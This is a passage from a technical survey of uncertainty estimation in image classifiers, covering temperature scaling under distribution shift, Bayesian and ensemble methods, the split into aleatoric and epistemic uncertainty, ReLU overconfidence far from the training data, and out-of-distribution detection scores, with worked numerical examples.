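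The two-class example shows why a temperature fitted on clean data may only partly correct confidence on shifted data. Suppose fog shrinks margins of 6 to 4 and lowers accuracy on those images from 95% to 70%. The raw confidence is then 0.98. The clean-data temperature of 2 reduces it to 0.88, still far above the 70% accuracy. Matching that accuracy would take a temperature of about 4.7, which could not have been determined from the clean data.

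An underconfident network behaves differently, because correcting it on clean images can make its calibration worse on damaged ones. Suppose its margins on clean images are 1.5, so its confidence is 0.82, and its accuracy is 90%. The fitted temperature is 0.68, which raises the confidence to 0.90. If blur then reduces the margins to 1.4 and the accuracy to 80%, the uncorrected confidence is 0.80, which matches the accuracy by luck, while the corrected confidence is 0.89. Minderer and colleagues described this effect in 2021. Shifts tend to push networks towards overconfidence, so a network that starts out underconfident can look better calibrated on damaged images without being better in general.

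Hekler and colleagues found the same pattern in their newer networks. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the networks' uncorrected ECE fell as the corruption became more severe. For EVA, temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. The 2019 finding that calibration on clean data doesn't guarantee calibration under shift therefore still holds, but for these networks the correction itself can make calibration under shift worse.

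Results from 2026 mostly agree. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures on clear scenes for models of satellite images. Under heavy simulated cloud, the correction changed one model's ECE from 0.400 to 0.403. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* applied temperatures fitted on one hospital collection of X-rays to another. The changes in ECE were small and inconsistent, but confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four settings. That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because each task had two classes and each fitted temperature was below 1, so the correction would have raised the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong, on any data.

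The 2021 study also qualifies the 2019 one. Ovadia and colleagues found that, across the methods they compared, better calibration on clean data usually didn't carry over to shifted data. But when Minderer and colleagues compared architectures, the best-calibrated ones on clean ImageNet were also among the best on several shifted collections. Choosing a better base network may therefore improve calibration under shift more than choosing a better correction does. In support of this, Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction they used.

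### What carries over to another distribution

The formula for temperature scaling ensures that predicted labels, and therefore accuracy, stay the same on any data. With two classes, it also preserves the ranking of examples by predicted probability. Calibration, however, depends on the data. On new data from the same source, a temperature fitted on enough examples comes close to the lowest cross-entropy that any single temperature could reach, which usually means a low ECE. On data from another source, the best temperature may be higher or lower, or there may be no single temperature that works.

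If the kind of shift is known, part of the guarantee can be restored. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives the conditions for one common method, which gives more weight to validation examples that resemble the new data and then refits the correction. The method needs no labels from the new source, but a given input must have the same label probabilities in the old and new data, and every kind of input in the new data must also occur in the old. It can't correct for fog, for example, if all the validation photographs are clear. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph. If the shift multiplies all the logits by the same factor, a single new temperature restores calibration. This cut the ECE from 0.085 to 0.024 on one real data set, but finding the temperature required labels from the shifted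 data.

Without such labels, one can still make the correction more cautious. Roschewitz and colleagues enlarged the validation data by about a tenth with photographs of textures unrelated to any of their tasks. Temperature scaling fitted on this mixture gave the most consistent calibration under shift across their eight tasks, at least as good as a method designed for calibration under shift. The textures probably raise the fitted temperature and so lower confidence everywhere, which would also explain why calibration on unshifted data sometimes got substantially worse.

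A modest number of labels from the new source is more useful than any of these assumptions. With 500 labelled images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most about 0.02, small enough to reveal a gap of 0.4 like the one under cloud. The same images are also enough to refit a single temperature.

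## What does uncertainty about the model itself add?

Temperature scaling adjusts the output of one trained network, but training the same design again would give a different network. The starting weights are random, the training examples are shuffled, and the training set is only one of many possible samples. Suppose two training runs on the same photographs give equally accurate networks, but for one blurry image the first assigns 0.9 to "cat" and the second assigns 0.1. Someone who trained only the first can't tell from its confidence of 0.9 that another random seed would have reversed the answer. As Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, a single probability vector can represent uncertainty about the label, but not about the vector itself.

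### Averaging over many sets of weights

The Bayesian remedy is to consider every possible set of weights $\theta$ and give each one a probability based on how well it fits the training data $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the prior, which is the probability given to those weights before any data arrive, and the result is called the posterior. A Bayesian neural network predicts with an average over the posterior, the posterior predictive distribution:

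$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Suppose only two sets of weights were possible, A and B, with equal prior probabilities. If A gives the recorded labels a probability of 0.02 and B gives them 0.005, their posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If A assigns 0.9 to "cat" on a new image and B assigns 0.1, the averaged prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

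With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the negative logarithm of the posterior is the total cross-entropy plus a weight-decay penalty. Ordinary training with weight decay therefore searches only for the most probable set of weights.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods average the predictions of a limited number of weight settings. The methods differ in how they choose those settings.

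**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** comes closest to the true posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling without friction over a landscape of height $-\log p(\theta \mid D)$, so probable weights lie in the valleys. Each round gives the ball a random momentum $r$ and follows its path in small steps, using the gradient at each one. On an exact path, the total energy

$$H(\theta, r) = -\log p(\theta \mid D) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|^2$$

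would stay constant. The small steps introduce errors, so the algorithm accepts the endpoint with probability $\min(1, e^{-\Delta H})$, where $\Delta H$ is the change in energy, and otherwise keeps the old weights. A long enough run visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability, whatever the posterior's shape. But each step needs a gradient over the entire training set, because the noisy gradients of ordinary training would spoil the acceptance rule. With 1,000 steps per path, one proposed set of weights costs 1,000 passes through the data, which is more than many image networks need for their whole training. The ball may also rarely cross from one valley to another. Researchers mostly use the method on small networks, or as a reference for checking cheaper ones.

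**Variational inference** replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$, usually an independent bell curve for each weight, and trains the centres and widths of the curves to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\bigl[-\log p(D \mid \theta)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(\theta)\bigr).$$

This is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior. The divergence heavily penalises $q$ for covering weights that are improbable under the posterior, so the fitted curves tend to be too narrow. For example, if two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the best independent curves each have a standard deviation of only 0.14. *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) adds that such approximations often cover only one of the posterior's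 many peaks.

**Monte Carlo dropout** needs almost no change to an existing network. Dropout sets a random share of the values inside a network to zero at each training step, and people normally switch it off after training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same input several times and averaging the results, which they interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. The spread of the results depends on the dropout rate. In a model with one weight $w$ and one input $x$, dropping the input at rate $\rho$ and rescaling it when it is kept gives a standard deviation of $|wx|\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}$. This is a third of the output's size at a rate of 0.1 and equal to the output's size at 0.5. These ratios don't depend on how many examples were used to fit $w$.

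A **deep ensemble** is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starts, with their predictions averaged. The networks usually reach different minima of the training loss, so they cover parts of the posterior that a single Gaussian misses, though not necessarily in the right proportions.

An average over ten predictions costs roughly this much:

| Method | Training | Stored numbers per weight | Network runs per input |
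|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | A long simulation for each sample | 10 | 10 |
| Variational inference | About one run, with noisier gradients | 2 | 10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One ordinary run | 1 | 10 |
| Deep ensemble | Ten ordinary runs | 10 | 10 |

### Splitting the total into noise and disagreement

Averaging changes the prediction, but the individual predictions contain more information than their average does. The usual way to extract it starts from entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Writing $p_\theta$ for the prediction of one set of weights and $\bar p$ for the average prediction,

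$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p_\theta)\bigr]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The last term, the mutual information between the label and the weights, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each model's prediction to $\bar p$. It is zero only when all the models make the same prediction. The estimate from several dropout passes is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, as in *Beyond Accuracy*.

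Here are two pairs of models, each asked about one image:

| Predictions | Average | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both pairs have an average confidence of 0.5 and the same total entropy. In the first pair, the models make fairly confident but contradictory predictions, so finding out which model is right would help a lot, while in the second pair it wouldn't help at all. Conventionally, expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty.

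Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) give mutual information a more concrete meaning in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. For a Bayesian model, it equals the expected regret, which is the extra log loss from predicting with the average instead of with the correct model. In the first pair, the expected loss is 0.693 with the average and 0.325 with the correct model, so the mutual information is 0.368.

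The conventional reading fits simple problems well. Suppose we are estimating the bias of a coin that is in fact fair. After 100 flips, the mutual information between the next flip and the bias is about 0.005 nats, and after 1,000 it is about 0.0005, while the expected entropy stays near 0.693 nats. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives the same inverse relationship between mutual information and the amount of data for a broader class of models. To first order, the mutual information also grows with the variance of the model's prediction.

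Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier derive a similar split from any proper score, so it need not be based on entropy. With the Brier score, the first pair has a total of 0.5, of which 0.18 is noise and 0.32 is disagreement. With plain classification error, two models that assign 0.9 and 0.6 to the same class have zero disagreement because they choose the same label, but their mutual information is 0.063 nats. The size of "epistemic uncertainty" therefore depends on which mistakes the user cares about.

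The answer also depends on whether the uncertainty is about the weights or the predictions. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies such redundancy. Rügamer objects to equating epistemic uncertainty with variation in the predictions, since uncertainty about the weights can remain when the predictions no longer vary. For someone using a classifier, variation in the predictions matters more.

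A small ensemble also limits how much disagreement the measure can register. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) shows that disagreement among $M$ equally weighted models adds at most $\log M$ to the entropy. For five networks, the limit is 1.61 nats, however unusual the input, while the total entropy over 1,000 classes can reach 6.9 nats.

### Evidential models: a spread from a single pass

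Running ten networks for every input takes about ten times the computation of running one. Evidential models are meant to provide the same information in one pass, using a single network trained to output a distribution over probability vectors. For classification, this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number $\alpha_k$ per class. The average probability it gives class $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$, where $S$ is the sum of all the $\alpha_k$, and a larger $S$ means a narrower distribution. For two classes, the outputs (2, 2) and (200, 200) both average to (0.5, 0.5). The first has a mutual information of 0.110 nats and the second about 0.001, so the second is meant to indicate little uncertainty about the model, even though both classes are equally likely.

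The training data do not determine $S$, because each training image comes with a label, not a distribution over probabilities. If training scores only the average prediction, the outputs (2, 2) and (200, 200) always get the same loss. If training instead averages the log loss over the Dirichlet distribution, then for an image whose two possible labels are equally likely, the loss is 0.833 at (2, 2) and 0.694 at (200, 200). Training can then keep lowering the loss by increasing $S$, even if the training set contains few similar images. Preventing this requires an added penalty, whose strength largely determines the reported uncertainty.

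*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compared the epistemic uncertainty of evidential models with a reference distribution. Across various sample sizes, the models' uncertainty was arbitrary and closely tied to the strength of the penalty. When training scored only the average prediction, repeated runs on the same data could give very different results.

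Evidential models also do poorly at the tasks people want them for. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) built *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods, and tested the methods with a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. In selective prediction, both evidential methods did consistently worse than a single ordinary network. They were also among the worst at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. So although they take little compute to run, there is little reason to prefer their uncertainty estimates to ordinary confidence.

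### Does disagreement measure ignorance?

Researchers were already questioning these measures and methods in 2022, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 dispute whether even the better ones capture what a model has failed to learn. One objection is that networks trained in the same way can all make the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to measure. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with ten networks that predicted a number, along with its noise level, from a single input. On part of the range, the true curve oscillated too fast for the networks to fit, but the data had almost no noise. The networks' noise estimates included their own errors, so the aleatoric estimate was too high there and the epistemic estimate too low. For example, if a model's predictions are off by 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average squared error is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, which looks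 like noise with a standard deviation of about 0.51.

Jiménez and colleagues also checked how much of the variation in predictions an ensemble captures. They drew 20 new training sets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. Predictions varied more across all these networks than across an ensemble trained on one data set, because the ensemble only reflected differences in random seeds. These experiments were on regression, where the effects are easiest to see, but the decomposition behind the argument about shared errors also covers classification. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Low disagreement is then weak evidence that a prediction is right, although high disagreement is still a good reason to doubt it.

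Another objection is that the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty can conflict with the usual way of measuring it, as Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Textbooks define it as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove, while most papers measure it by mutual information. Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be up or down. All the training data come from region A, where labels are coin flips whatever the switch's position. In region B, the first label has a probability of 0.9 if the switch is up and 0.1 if it is down. For an input in region B, the two possible models predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), as in the worked example, and the mutual information is 0.368 nats. A million more examples from region A would leave it at 0.368, but ten labels from region B would reduce it to about 0.006 or less. This case is extreme because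 no training data come from region B. If even a small share did, more data would eventually help, but with a share of one in 10,000, it would take thousands of examples to make much difference.

Young then trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true mutual information stayed at 0.368. The members agreed because each had learned the best available prediction for region B, (0.5, 0.5). That prediction is perfectly calibrated over many settings of the switch, so no calibration test would reveal the problem. This result applies to networks that learn from many related problems at once, which isn't how people usually train deep ensembles. Young also analysed ensembles trained on one data set, using linear models with more weights than examples. Doubling the scale of the random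 starting weights in these models quadruples the variance between members, and therefore the apparent epistemic uncertainty, without any change in the data.

In a 2026 paper, summarised in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), Sale and colleagues defended the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that "reducible" always means reducible within a stated setup, which might allow more data, new input features or a larger class of models, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another. On this view, the criticisms apply to particular formulas and hidden assumptions, not to the distinction itself. Young anticipates this reply and argues that it abandons the definition as usually written, which many systems still rely on when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source.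 Both sides accept that reducibility depends on what one is allowed to change. The remaining dispute is partly about words, but there is still a practical problem, because users can't tell from a single epistemic score whether to collect more of the same data or data of a different kind.

Alamri and colleagues take a middle position, and their experiments show how easily one kind of uncertainty can be mistaken for the other. They used a two-class problem with known true probabilities. Networks with only one or two hidden units remained too uncertain even with 20,000 training examples, which would normally suggest noise in the data, but wider networks removed the excess uncertainty. In another test, an overconfident network became more uncertain with more data while its predictions moved closer to the truth. Uncertainty alone also can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. If the true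 probability of a class is 0.7, a model that predicts 0.3 has exactly the right entropy, 0.611 nats, but gives the wrong class the higher probability.

Others want to go beyond two categories. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories can't cover all the quantities researchers care about, and that mutual information doesn't directly measure how much uncertainty can be removed in the long run. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) considers the distinction too limited for language-model agents that converse with users. For example, the uncertainty caused by an ambiguous request is irreducible if the agent has to answer at once, but a follow-up question can resolve it.

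The theoretical arguments don't settle whether the estimates are useful in practice. In the *probly* benchmark on ImageNet, a single ordinary network was highly competitive in selective prediction, though some ensemble methods beat it. Results on detecting unfamiliar inputs conflict. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier found that mutual information was the best score, while Aldomà and colleagues found that expected entropy did better. But Aldomà and colleagues measured accuracy on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, so a score could also do well on their test by finding ordinary mistakes.

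In the *probly* benchmark, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty for active learning, in which a system chooses the examples for people to label next. Epistemic uncertainty should have had its largest advantage in this task, because a model learns little from labels on noisy examples. On tabular data, most methods failed to beat an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples.

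Paplhám and colleagues' results suggest that active learning is a poor test of epistemic uncertainty, because even a perfect estimate could fail it. They used datasets in which several people had labelled each image, including about fifty labels per image for the CIFAR-10 test set. This let them estimate the true label probabilities and calculate each model's regret, which mutual information is supposed to estimate. Selecting images for labelling by their true regret worked less well than selecting them by ordinary scores such as entropy. In active learning, the value of a new label depends on how much it improves the model on all other inputs, and correcting a large error on one unusual image may have little effect elsewhere.

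They then ranked 14 methods by how well their epistemic scores identified regret. On CIFAR-10, this ranking correlated only weakly with the rankings for active learning (0.18) and for detecting unfamiliar images, whether those were similar to the training images (0.18) or very different from them (0.04). Its correlation with the ranking for selective prediction was 0.96, but mainly because the inputs with the highest regret also had the highest total risk. On one collection of tree photographs, where the networks had learned from several people's labels and less of the risk was regret, that correlation fell to 0.25. A method that does best on one of these tasks may therefore be a poor choice for another.

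A high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates does not prove that a method has failed, though this is a common criticism. An earlier benchmark found correlations of at least 0.78 and concluded that methods were measuring the same thing twice. However, Paplhám and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the true values of the two uncertainties on CIFAR-10, because the networks made most of their errors on images that people also found ambiguous. On two collections where the true risk and the regret clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates typically brought results only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal trade-off than using the better one alone. There is still little evidence that current methods can separate the two kinds of uncertainty when the separation would matter.

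## Why are classifiers confident about inputs unlike their training data?

Uncertainty about the model should be greatest for inputs unlike anything in the training set, but a single trained network is often highly confident about them. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this is bound to happen in ReLU networks, a very common kind, once the input is far enough from the training data.

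### A proof for ReLU networks

A ReLU network alternates layers that multiply and add with units that keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For any input, some units pass their value on and the rest output zero. As long as this on-off pattern stays the same, the network computes its logits by multiplying the input by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector, which makes them an affine function, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and a network with finitely many units has finitely many regions.

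Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a ray. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions to visit, so the ray eventually stays in one of them for good. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$, so it changes at a constant rate. If $k^*$ is the class with the largest slope, its probability is

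$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} \exp\bigl(\alpha\,(v_l - v_{k^*}) \cdot x + a_l - a_{k^*}\bigr)}.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, every exponent falls towards minus infinity and the confidence tends to 1. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest slope. If no two rows of $V$ are identical, such ties occur only along a negligible set of directions, so the theorem covers "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

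Suppose a two-class network has a single input $x$ and, for positive $x$, logits $(2x, -x)$. The margin is $3x$, so the confidence is 0.953 at $x = 1$ and 0.9999 at $x = 3$. If the training data all lie between 0 and 1, the training loss does not penalise the confidence at $x = 3$.

Temperature scaling doesn't help. With a temperature of 10, the margin becomes $0.3x$, and the network is as confident at $x = 10$ and $x = 30$ as it was at $x = 1$ and $x = 3$. Any fixed temperature only changes how far out the problem starts. It also leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged, so no confidence threshold can accept the input at $x = 1$ while rejecting the one at $x = 3$.

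The fault lies in the architecture and not in the softmax. A radial basis function network computes its logits from distances to the training points $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from their centers. Far from all the centers, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability near $1/K$. For example, with logits $3e^{-(x-1)^2}$ and 0, the confidence is 0.953 at $x = 1$ but drops to 0.514 at $x = 3$.

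Pixel values are bounded between 0 and 1, and a ray soon leaves that range, so the theorem implies nothing about any real image. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). When they clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. The clipped images are unusual, since at a factor of 8.1 clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum.

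Ordinary photographs are a fairer test. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.80 on house numbers, compared with 0.95 on its own test images. Unaltered noise didn't always fool the networks either: the digit network's average confidence on it was only 0.46. But after a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, the average was 1.000 for every network. Overconfidence inside the image range is thus an experimental finding about particular networks. (Training for low confidence on noise can reduce it, and certificates can bound it near a given image.)

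### What a Bayesian last layer changes

The proof assumes one fixed set of weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied what happens if a Gaussian distribution replaces it and the prediction is an average. For a two-class network whose margin has mean $m$ and variance $v$ at some input, the averaged confidence is approximately

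$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

Far from the data, $m$ grows in proportion to the distance and $v$ in proportion to its square, so the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate and the confidence levels off below 1.

In the example, the margin is $3x$. If the 3 is uncertain, with the standard deviation given at the top of each column, the confidences are:

| Input | No uncertainty | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 |
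|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.804 |
| $x = 3$ | 0.9999 | 0.986 | 0.828 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.992 | 0.831 |

When the Gaussian over the weights has a standard deviation of 1, the confidence limit is still 0.992, which is too high to indicate uncertainty. A wider distribution lowers the limit but also reduces confidence on inputs near the training data. With many weights, the proven bound depends on the narrowest direction of the Gaussian, so it can be very loose.

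Kristiadi and colleagues proved that treating only the last layer this way is enough. Their main method, a Laplace approximation, centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss, so the distribution is wider in directions where the loss is flatter. The method needs no retraining, and with two classes the closed-form approximation does not change any predicted label.

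They tested it on noise images multiplied by 100. For a network trained on two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on this noise was 98.9% without correction, 97.6% with temperature scaling and 50.6% with the Bayesian last layer. The Bayesian last layer also lowered average confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The test favoured the method because they had chosen the width of the prior partly to give low confidence on noise images.

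The proof covers only two classes, but experiments with ten were mostly favourable. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the Bayesian last layer cut a CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but a digit network stayed at 99.9%. Applying the Bayesian approximation to all the layers brought the digit network down to 55.6%. Gains on real photographs were small, with the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images rising from 95.8% to 96.4%. Reducing confidence on remote noise evidently does little to help with unfamiliar photographs.

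A follow-up by the same researchers, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), removes the remaining overconfidence at infinity. It adds a random function whose variance is almost zero near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator in the formula then outgrows the numerator, so the confidence tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$. The confidence can remain well above this limit even far from the data. In the example with standard deviation 1, adding a variance of $0.1x^3$ gives a confidence of 0.925 at $x = 1$, 0.81 at $x = 100$ and 0.54 at $x = 10{,}000$.

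### Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Most out-of-distribution detection methods leave the network unchanged. They compute a score from its outputs or internal values and use a threshold on that score to decide which inputs to reject. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, and it remains hard to beat on many benchmarks.

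Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so the logits (10, 7) and (2, −1) both give a confidence of 0.953. The energy score keeps their overall size:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy is −10.05 for the first pair and −2.05 for the second. The detector treats inputs with higher energy as less familiar, because training tends to produce large logits on familiar inputs. Far from the training data, energy can either fall or rise. With logits $(2x, -x)$, the energy falls as $x$ grows, so a remote input looks more and more familiar. With logits $(-x, -4x)$, the confidence is the same but the energy rises, and the detector would reject the input.

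Other scores ignore the logits and use the features, meaning the values in the last hidden layer. The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian to each class, with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share, and measures the distance from the input's features $h$ to the nearest class:

$$\min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

Because the score uses the covariance, a shift adds more to it in directions where the training data vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a shift of 2 adds 1 to the score in the first feature and 16 in the second.

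Nearest-neighbour scores do not assume that the features are Gaussian. They use the distance from $h$ to the $k$-th closest training example, which requires storing the training features. Both kinds of distance can detect the remote inputs of the ReLU theorem, because the features usually keep growing along a ray even as the confidence approaches 1. An unfamiliar class is harder to detect when it resembles a familiar one.

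### Does uncertainty about the label reveal where an input came from?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach. Confidence and energy reflect how clearly one of the known labels fits. Distances reflect whether the features are unusual. Whether the input came from another source is a different matter, as Bayes' rule shows. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is unfamiliar, the odds that $x$ is one of them are

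$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)},$$

where the two densities describe how likely $x$ is under the unfamiliar and familiar sources. The classifier estimates the probability of each label given that $x$ is familiar, and that quantity appears nowhere in the formula. A network trained to separate cars from trucks has no reason to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog happens to share the features that mark a truck, the network will confidently label it a truck.

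Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a 95% accurate network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 54%. On ImageNet, they found errors in both directions. Networks are uncertain about familiar photographs that show several objects, because these have no single correct label. Logit-based scores separated such photographs from new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Pictures of striped textures were unfamiliar, but the networks' uncertainty about them fell in the same range as for familiar images. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

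The language example is less convincing. A model trained on one collection of sentence pairs failed to flag more than 95% of the pairs from another, SNLI. But both collections use the same three labels, so a good classifier should often label the SNLI pairs rather than reject them.

To find out how much of the failure is avoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using features from both. Real detectors don't have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even this "oracle" made errors. For the largest network they tried, pretrained on internet-scale data, its shortfall was over 5% on a hard set of new ImageNet-like classes. They call the oracle's shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better on the same features. Much of the remaining error came from features irrelevant to the distinction. Keeping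 only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that helped with one unfamiliar collection hurt with others.

Modelling the training data directly doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Using a perfect model of the familiar data means rejecting inputs far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 86%. Rejecting only large values gives 92%, because very negative inputs are almost certainly familiar. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, would rank inputs in nearly the same order as this second rule and so outperform the perfect model. The best rule depends on which unfamiliar inputs will appear, and the training data contain no information about them.

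Li and colleagues also argue that Bayesian methods get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as training data accumulate. In the earlier example, 100 times as much data would typically reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, and the limiting confidence would rise from 0.992 to within $10^{-20}$ of 1. They found that a Bayesian last layer got worse at detection with more training data, until its performance was close to that of an ordinary network. The argument requires the data to tightly constrain the weights in every direction that matters, and Young's hidden-switch example shows that they may not.

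Adding an "other" class helps only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the classifier later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A larger experiment helps to test how far the objection goes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, a ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. They used eight unfamiliar collections, ranging from closely related new classes to handwritten digits and artificial images. One of their analyses split the familiar images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. These are the AUROCs for three detectors:

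| Detector | Finding misclassified familiar images | Unfamiliar against correctly classified | Unfamiliar against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The maximum softmax row supports the objection, because that score does not reliably distinguish difficult familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The row for GRAM, which uses correlations between values in many layers of the network, counts against the objection's strongest version. GRAM's score is useless for finding mistakes, yet it separates unfamiliar images equally well from easy and difficult familiar ones. A classifier's internal values can therefore hold evidence about an input's origin that is unrelated to uncertainty about the label. However, the figures include easy collections such as digits, and most detectors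 scored lowest on closely related new classes, where the objection has the most force.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports the same kind of gap between an oracle and practical detectors in separate experiments, which recorded how a network's features shift when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 settings, a linear classifier given labels for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated them with an AUROC of 87 to 100%, but no detector fitted to familiar data alone closed the gap. The information was often present, but the detectors had no way to identify which part of it mattered.

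Classifiers tend to be less confident about images unlike their training data, so low confidence is some evidence that an image is unfamiliar. The strength of that evidence depends on which unfamiliar images arrive, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the classifier will be less confident about any of them.

### Accuracy, adversarial training and detection

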